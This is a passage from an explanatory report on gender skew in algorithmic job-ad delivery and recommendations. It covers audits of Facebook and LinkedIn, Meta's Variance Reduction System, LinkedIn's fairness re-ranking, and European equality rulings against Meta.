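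Lambrecht and Tucker then collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers. These averaged 45 cents per click and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Among people aged 25 to 34, the difference was roughly 13 cents. One possible reason is that women who clicked on an online retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. The careers website paid about 12 cents per click for both women and men. This is compatible with the price explanation, because the website had set one maximum bid for everyone and would have lost the more expensive auctions instead of paying more. They call their evidence on price suggestive, since they could not see the other bids.

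More men than women also saw the ad on three other platforms. Women received 44 percent of the showings on Twitter, 41 percent on Google's display network (among users whose gender Google reported) and 14 percent on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where women clicked less often than men, but the published rate implies only about four clicks by women.

Ali and colleagues tested price more directly by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men were over 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent at the highest. Only the budget differed, so price does affect who sees an ad, as the invented auction predicts. But men's share varied by little more than 10 percentage points and was always higher at low budgets, so price cannot explain why some ads reach almost only men and others almost only women.

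### What a picture does to the audience

Ali and colleagues next kept the budget fixed and changed the content, using one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding text or a headline made little difference. Adding the picture raised the share of men to over 75 percent for the bodybuilding ad and the share of women to over 90 percent for the cosmetics ad.

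The skew was there from the start, which suggests that the system did not create it by adjusting the audience based on who clicked. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although women's and men's click rates had not changed significantly.

The researchers then took ten pictures, five likely to appeal to men and five to women, and made them 98 percent transparent. Facebook users saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. In a test aimed at all American adults, men made up about 60 percent of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 percent for the "female" ones. The visible versions produced almost the same results. People cannot have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have analysed the files and predicted who would be interested. The software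 may have learned these predictions from real clicks on similar pictures, so the test doesn't show that they were wrong.

Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of real jobs to the same group of registered voters in North Carolina. Each job had five versions of the ad, four showing people of different genders and races and one showing nobody. Men made up over 90 percent of the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs, while women made up over 65 percent for janitor jobs and up to 85 percent for supermarket cashier jobs. All the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers, which rules out price as the reason for the differences between jobs.

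The janitor ads also show that ad delivery does not always match the gender makeup of the workforce. Only about 29 percent of American janitors and building cleaners are women, but women's share of the ads' audience was at least 36 points higher. The software may have associated the ads with cleaning in general, including housekeeping jobs, which are mostly done by women, but the experiment did not test this.

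### Drivers for pizza and groceries

A platform could answer that more men than women have experience of forestry, and that the system was selecting qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same skills but whose workforces have different shares of women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98 percent of drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women. Other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If a system selects only for qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women.

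The ads used neutral wording and showed logos or offices instead of people. Imana and colleagues ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences. On Facebook, the two ads differed significantly in all nine tests. In the tests with drivers and engineers, the ad from the company that employed more women also reached more women. On LinkedIn, one of the nine tests barely reached significance. With nine tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result even if delivery doesn't differ.

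LinkedIn's result is reassuring, but the tests could have missed a moderate skew. In the set of results that the researchers break down, women made up 54 percent of the audience for the Instacart ad and 49 percent for the Domino's ad. This 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the true difference could be anything from zero to nearly 12 points.

Qualifications can't explain the Facebook result, because anyone able to deliver pizza can deliver groceries. A difference in interest might. Women may prefer to work for Instacart, perhaps because they already shop there or know other women who drive for it. The ads were also set to reach people likely to respond, which gave Facebook a reason to use any such preference.

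Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with a setting called "reach", which is meant to show the ad to as many people as possible. The differences shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine tests. So advertisers who ask for applicants instead of viewers may increase the skew without knowing it, although choosing "reach" does not remove it.

### Nine job ads, six countries

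*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) reports a test by the campaign group Global Witness of whether the pattern extends beyond the United States. According to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023), the group posted nine gender-neutral ads that linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. Global Witness specified only that the ads should go to adults in a given country, and used a setting that favours people likely to click on a link.

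The website Ekklesia reports how often job ads were shown to men and women in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Across the six countries, men received 90.9 percent of the showings of an ad for a mechanic, and women received 78.6 percent of those for a preschool teacher. In the Netherlands, 97 percent of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women, and 79 percent of those who saw one for a chef were men.

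The advertiser's targeting was the same for every job, so it cannot explain these differences. Having fewer women on Facebook, or a higher price for reaching them, would have pushed all the ads towards men. The predictions must therefore have differed between jobs, though perhaps not by much. In the invented auction without a price difference, predicted click rates of 1.1 percent for men and 0.83 percent for women would be enough to make the audience 91 percent men.

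AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an earlier European test, with ads for six jobs in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. All the ads used the masculine form of the job title, even for nurses, so grammar cannot explain differences between jobs. Imana and colleagues cite the test as a replication of the American findings on Facebook.

In a reply on Global Witness's page about its earlier British test, a Facebook spokesperson defended the system by saying it tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". The European tests did not control for interest or qualifications, so they cannot refute this. But even if women are less interested in a job on average, that is a poor reason to withhold the ad from a particular woman, and a system that maximises clicks does this to many women at once. Human rights bodies in the Netherlands and France have since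 ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, as Dotto (2025) of CNN and Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) report.

### Films, music and books

Recommenders for entertainment can sort their audience in the same way, by suggesting romances to women and war films to men. Roy and colleagues surveyed 630 people about which genres they associate with each gender, then looked for these stereotypes in two collections of film ratings, MovieLens 1M and Yahoo!Movie. For each user, they counted how many of the genre labels on the rated films fitted the male stereotype and how many fitted the female one. Their measure is:

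share who fit the stereotype = (1 − users who lean the other way / all users) × 100

If 25 of 100 users lean against the stereotype, the score is 75 percent. The formula subtracts only these users, so it treats users with equal counts as fitting the stereotype.

The score can be high even when women and men have the same tastes. If 70 of 100 users are men and every user rates more action films than romances, the score is 70 percent even though gender makes no difference. A fairer test would compare the score with the one the same films would give if the gender labels were shuffled among the users. The score also describes the films people rated, so it cannot show whether a recommender made their choices more stereotypical.

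Roy and colleagues found that adding the stereotypes to the rating data helped software predict users' gender. A recommender trained on such data therefore has indirect access to gender, much like the job platform with data on who follows pages about car repair.

The gender of the creators also matters in music and book recommendations, because singer and novelist are occupations. A list of suggested songs or novels can show mostly men in a job, even without pictures. An audit could compare women's share of the list with half, with their share of the catalogue, or with their share of what the user already plays or reads.

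The position of women's songs in a list matters as well as their number. If the last three songs in a list of ten are the only ones by women, women have 30 percent of the list but none of the first screen. One way to measure this is to weight each place by the attention it probably gets. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the three songs get only 11 percent of the attention.

A simple simulation shows how such a list could change what people listen to. Suppose women made 30 percent of the songs that listeners choose for themselves. The recommender favours songs that are already popular, and this makes women's share of its suggestions one tenth lower than their share of recent listening. If r is the proportion of listening that comes from suggestions, then:

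next share = (1 − r) × 30 + r × 0.9 × current share

Women's share settles at about 27 percent if half of all listening comes from suggestions, and at about 16 percent if 90 percent does. The same small bias lowers women's share far more when people rarely choose for themselves. These numbers are invented, and estimating them for a real service would require records of both suggestions and independent choices.

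### Job sites and recruiters' searches

Employers use software to find and select candidates as well as to advertise jobs. *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, a survey of Dutch employers by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that 96 percent advertised vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn, 71 percent used them to search for candidates, and about 12 percent used algorithms to select applicants. Employers hardly ever checked these systems for fairness.

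A job seeker may pass through two rankings, one that determines which vacancies she sees and another that determines whether a recruiter sees her. If each gave women 80 percent of the chance that equally qualified men had, women would have 64 percent of men's chance of getting through both, so an audit of either ranking alone would understate the disadvantage.

Language models could also bring gender into these rankings, because they can read a whole résumé, including the first name and any mention of parental leave. When Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés, giving the applicant a woman's name led the model to make her younger and less experienced. The experiment did not test job recommendations, however. To test a job recommender, researchers could give it pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the vacancies at the top of each list. They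 would also need to vary hobbies and career breaks, which may signal gender even when names are removed.

### Why outsiders know so little

Facebook users see only the job ads shown to them, whereas newspaper readers can also look through ads meant for other people. As Ali and colleagues point out, a Facebook user cannot tell whether the system has predicted that they are not interested in working at a lumber yard. Researchers could create accounts with different genders and compare the ads each one receives, but this takes a lot of work and most platforms forbid it. Such a comparison also doesn't show what caused a difference. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an earlier study by Datta and colleagues in which female Google accounts saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs, but Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or the users were responsible.

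Buying ads gives researchers better control, but they learn only about their own ads and only what the platform reports. Facebook breaks down an ad's audience by gender, while LinkedIn did not when Imana and colleagues ran their tests. They got around this by uploading North Carolina voter records of only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. But LinkedIn hid the county if an ad had reached two or fewer people there, which left the gender of 31 to 43 percent of viewers unknown.

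The tests are also expensive. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 and several months of preparation on three pairs of jobs, and Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500. Both studies sampled only a few kinds of jobs, and the most recent delivery test, by Global Witness, dates from 2023. Platforms can change their systems without notice, so the figures may no longer describe what users see.

Even a perfect count of who saw a job ad would not show whether equally suitable women and men had the same chance of seeing it, because outsiders cannot tell which users were qualified or would have wanted the job. Outsiders also cannot find out which viewers applied and who was hired. The platforms could answer part of this themselves by showing a sample of job ads to randomly chosen users and comparing the clicks of women and men with the system's predictions.

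## Re-ranking, limits on ad delivery, and equality rulings

Re-ranking reorders a finished list to meet a stated condition, such as a minimum share of women, without changing the software that scored the candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method that LinkedIn built into Recruiter, a product employers use to search the site's members for candidates.

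When a recruiter enters search criteria, the system finds the members who meet them and works out the share of women among them. That share becomes the target. Another program scores each candidate by how likely a successful hire is, and the re-ranking step builds the final list from the top down. At every position k, the list should satisfy this condition:

k × target share, rounded down ≤ women in the first k places ≤ k × target share, rounded up

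For a pool that is 30 percent women, the limits for the top ten are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the position | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Minimum number of women so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum number of women so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

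Before filling each place, the software checks whether either gender is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum.

Suppose the ten highest scores all belong to men. The software gives the first three places to the top three men. It has to put a woman in fourth place, so it picks the one with the highest score, and it puts the next two highest-scoring women in seventh and tenth place. The men who originally ranked eighth, ninth and tenth drop out of the top ten.

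The three women then have 30 percent of the places but get only 17 percent of the attention, using the same attention weights as in the earlier list of songs. The rule also limits women to three places in the top ten, even if they have the ten highest scores, because it guarantees men at least seven.

### LinkedIn's live test

In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked lists to a random half of hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. Re-ranking raised the share of searches that met the minimum at every position from 33 to 95 percent. Among the top 100 candidates, the gender with the larger shortfall typically received about 77 percent of its target share without re-ranking (for example, 23 women instead of 30) and about 99 percent with it.

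Recruiters sent, and candidates accepted, about as many messages as before. Both differences were within 1 percent and not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users.

The rise to 95 percent is unsurprising, since the software enforces the condition that the test measured. The message figures are more informative because they suggest that re-ranking did not give recruiters less suitable candidates. However, they combine messages to women and men, so they do not show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

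### When the pool is already skewed

The method takes its target from the pool, so it copies any skew in the pool. Suppose half the people who could do a job are women, but the recruiter asks for ten years of work without a break, or many qualified women leave a keyword off their profiles. If the search then returns a pool that is 30 percent women, a top ten with three women counts as representative. LinkedIn could use the share of women among all candidates instead, but Geyik and colleagues point out that this would ignore qualifications.

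Small groups can also be missing from the top places. In a pool with 9 percent women, the rule does not require a woman until the twelfth place. If a company combines gender with age bands, creating four or more groups, LinkedIn's version can miss some of the minimums. The researchers also designed a version that can change earlier places, and they proved that it always meets the minimums.

An image search engine could use the same rule if it labelled the perceived gender of the people in its pictures. For "nurse", a target of 13 percent men, their share of American nurses, would require a man by the eighth picture, while a target of half would require one by the second. The company would have to choose the target itself, because an image search has no pool of qualified candidates to base it on.

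### Meta's Variance Reduction System

An advertising platform holds a new auction each time it can show someone an ad, so it has no finished list of viewers to reorder. Meta therefore corrects the bids while an ad is running, using its Variance Reduction System. It built the system to settle a case in which the US Justice Department alleged that Facebook's targeting options and delivery of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination by sex, race and several other traits.

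In the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054 and to reduce differences by sex and estimated race in the delivery of housing ads. The agreement did not cover job ads. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) reports that Meta voluntarily extended its system for reducing these differences to US job and credit ads in October 2023. Austin also announced an extension to housing and job ads in Canada, but none to Europe.

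The system compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience. These are the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Users who see many ads count for more. For gender, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's share of showings| + |women's eligible share − women's share of showings|)

If women are half of the eligible audience but get 25 percent of the showings of a mechanic's ad, the variance is ½ × (25 + 25) = 25 percentage points.

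*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta narrows the gap. The software regularly counts how often it has shown an ad to each gender, adding random noise to protect privacy. When the ad could next appear, a control program receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and a signal indicating whether women have received too many or too few of the showings. It then decides whether to change the bid. The program does not receive the user's gender, but it has learned which patterns of activity tend to accompany showings that narrow the gap. Traits that let a recommender sort people by gender can therefore also help correct the result.

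In the earlier invented auction for a mechanic's job, the ad was worth 1.1 cents for a man and 0.9 cents for a woman, and it reached 750 men and 250 women. Multiplying the bid for women by 1.22 makes the ad worth 1.1 cents for everyone, so it reaches 750 of each. Multiplying the bid for men by 0.82 makes it worth 0.9 cents for everyone, so it reaches 250 of each. Both changes reduce the variance to zero, but lowering the bid for men takes the ad away from 500 men without showing it to any more women, which lawyers and researchers call levelling down.

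In Meta's two-week test on housing ads, the number of ads with a gender variance above 10 points fell by 54 percent when the system could only raise bids and by 76 percent when it could also lower them.

### What the reviewer and outside researchers found

The settlement required an independent reviewer, and Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 showings, 95.1 percent had a gender variance of 10 points or less (91.7 percent was required), and 85.5 percent met the same limit for estimated race (81 percent was required). Guidehouse found that Meta had complied. It also made six observations, which it said did not change that finding. One was that Meta's sampling of the eligible audience introduced no bias, while others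 concerned possible weak points, such as samples that were smaller than intended.

Guidehouse worked with totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on, although it advertised something else, such as golf or a university.

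The system clearly reduced racial skew. All 18 pairs in the race tests had a variance above 10 points without it and below 10 points with it. It had little to correct in the gender tests, because 15 of the 18 ads were within 5 points without it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads the system had adjusted, which tends to make those ads look close to the target.

Along with the improvement, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised advertisers' cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad that usually went mostly to Black women, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, an outcome known as levelling down.

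They also labelled the hair-product ad as a job ad. Black users then received 55 to 60 percent of the showings, compared with 43 to 44 percent under the housing label and 60 to 65 percent without the system. Meta's voluntary correction for job ads therefore seems much weaker than the one it had to make for housing. This check used a single ad and measured racial skew, so it cannot show how much the system corrects gender skew in real job ads.

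Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. Variance counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also give every ad above a minimum size the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of showings. Meta could therefore leave most showings uncorrected and still meet the target for race, although the researchers do not claim that it did.

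Separate targets for sex and race can also hide a combined disadvantage. An ad could reach the right shares of women and Black people but hardly any Black women. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticises this gap.

As an alternative, the researchers divided each ad's budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Employers could not easily do this themselves, because Meta does not let them target US job ads by gender, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

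### The end of court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The settlement does not require Meta to keep the system after that date, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept it. Meta had to report on its compliance every four months, but the department's web page on the case lists only five reports, the last from October 2024.

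A new federal case of this kind is also less likely than in 2022. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral practices that have unequal effects.

### How indirect discrimination works

Because Meta settled, no American court decided whether the skew in its ad delivery broke the law. Two European equality bodies have since answered that question for job ads, using the concept of indirect discrimination.

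Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their sex, as a garage would if it told Facebook to show its vacancy only to men. Indirect discrimination needs no such instruction and no bad intention. Under EU equality law, it has three elements:

1. A company applies a practice that looks neutral, because the same rule covers everyone.
2. The practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other.
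3. The company cannot justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Once a complainant establishes facts that support a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. This matters for ad delivery because only the platform can see how the software chose the audience.

Showing each ad to the people most likely to respond is a neutral practice in this sense. It disadvantages women when the vacancy is for a mechanic and men when it is for a receptionist, because those who aren't shown the ad cannot respond to it. Meta could argue that relevant ads help users and save employers money, which are legitimate aims.

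Necessity is harder to show because a company has to explain why a less harmful method would not work, and Meta had already used one in the United States. Meta could reply that the American system made ads more expensive, and a court would then have to weigh that cost against the lost opportunities.

### The Dutch and French decisions

The evidence for both cases came from the Global Witness test, in which women made up 97 percent of the Dutch audience for a receptionist ad. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the tests led to four complaints by the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes.

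The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute reasoned that showing job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discrimination. The institute found that the tests supported a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also found that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

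According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that the algorithm could use data on gender and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. A Meta spokesperson has said that the company bars advertisers from targeting job ads by gender. That ban addresses what advertisers do, but the institute's finding concerns how Meta's own software delivers ads after an advertiser has set the audience.

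The tests did not control for users' interest in the jobs, but this matters less in law than in research, because the tests showed an unequal result and Meta had the data to explain it. Even if Meta had shown that the predictions matched users' real interests, it would still have had to justify withholding the ads from interested women.

On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights authority, similarly found that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender and classed this as indirect discrimination, Reuters reports. Meta rejected the decision. The authority's description of the system sounds closer to direct discrimination, which companies can rarely justify. If the software uses gender to decide who sees a job ad, a future complainant could argue that the practice is not neutral and therefore discriminates directly.

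Neither decision is legally binding. Dutch courts take the institute's opinions into account, but a complainant has to sue to get damages or an enforceable order. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) says that the authority's decisions do not bind the parties. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authority can order it to act by a deadline, and if the company still does not comply, it can publish a special report naming the company. It can also present its analysis to a court hearing a case.

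It is unclear whether Meta changed its European ad delivery in response to either decision. A German case from 2026 could help future complainants, although it concerned fraud. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that judges in Frankfurt held that Meta's ad auction and feed ranking amount to control over content. Meta therefore lost the legal protection for companies that merely store other people's material. The ruling does not bind equality bodies elsewhere, but it makes it harder for Meta to argue that advertisers and users determine who sees a job ad.

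### Why a picture of a nurse is harder to challenge

Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing job, and Facebook shows the ad almost only to women. A man looking for such a job has lost a chance to apply, and men as a group have less access to a service. Both the disadvantage and the people who suffer it are identifiable in principle, even if only Meta knows who they are.

Suppose an image generator draws a woman whenever someone asks for a nurse. Male and female users get the same pictures, so neither sex receives a worse service. The pictures may harm male nurses, or men who might have become nurses, but most of these men are not customers of the generator. They would have to show that the pictures put them at a particular disadvantage, and the small shifts in belief found in experiments would hardly be enough.

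EU law also treats content differently from access. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. Countries may go further, but under the directive alone, a complaint about who appears in a picture would fail, while a complaint about who received a job ad might succeed.

A discrimination claim can sometimes succeed without an identified victim. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice found direct discrimination after a Belgian employer said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had complained. That statement came from an employer and concerned its own hiring, so a hospital that illustrated its vacancies only with women would be closer to this case than the company that made the image generator. The hospital's pictures would still be much weaker evidence than an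 open refusal to hire men.

A claim against a generator would be stronger if the product worked worse for one sex. For example, a service that turns customers' selfies into professional portraits might repeatedly dress female surgeons as nurses. A surgeon who paid for a usable portrait and did not get one would be disadvantaged as a customer, much like the man who missed the job ad.

Advertising rules can cover some pictures that equality law does not. Since 2019, the British advertising code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. It applies to advertisers who publish a picture, however they made it, but an ordinary picture of a female nurse would be unlikely to break it. The US order on neutrality in AI purchases concerns the content of pictures, but it only affects what federal agencies buy and gives male nurses no legal claim.

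### What the EU's platform and AI laws add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, or predicting a person's interests from their data. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes how the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this duty before the October 2025 elections. The court found that Meta had broken the rules on user choice. Facebook and Instagram had an option without profiling, but it was hard to find. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the apps also returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them.

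Such an option does little for job seekers, because it applies to the feed while the advertising auction can continue as before. A woman who does not know that she is missing job ads also has little reason to look for a setting. The Act bans ads based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but gender is not included. It also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. This duty is more useful here because it applies even if nobody complains, though it sets no limit on how skewed a job ad's audience can be.

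The EU's AI Act is more specific about work. It classes AI systems meant for recruitment as high-risk and expressly includes those that place targeted job ads or evaluate candidates. Their developers must examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Meta could argue that its delivery software handles all kinds of ads and is not meant for recruitment, but Meta's separate category for job ads weakens that argument. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

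An ordinary image generator does not become high-risk under the AI Act merely because a user asks it for a picture of a nurse. The Act requires the provider to mark its images as AI-generated in a machine-readable format, but it does not regulate the proportion of men among the nurses shown.
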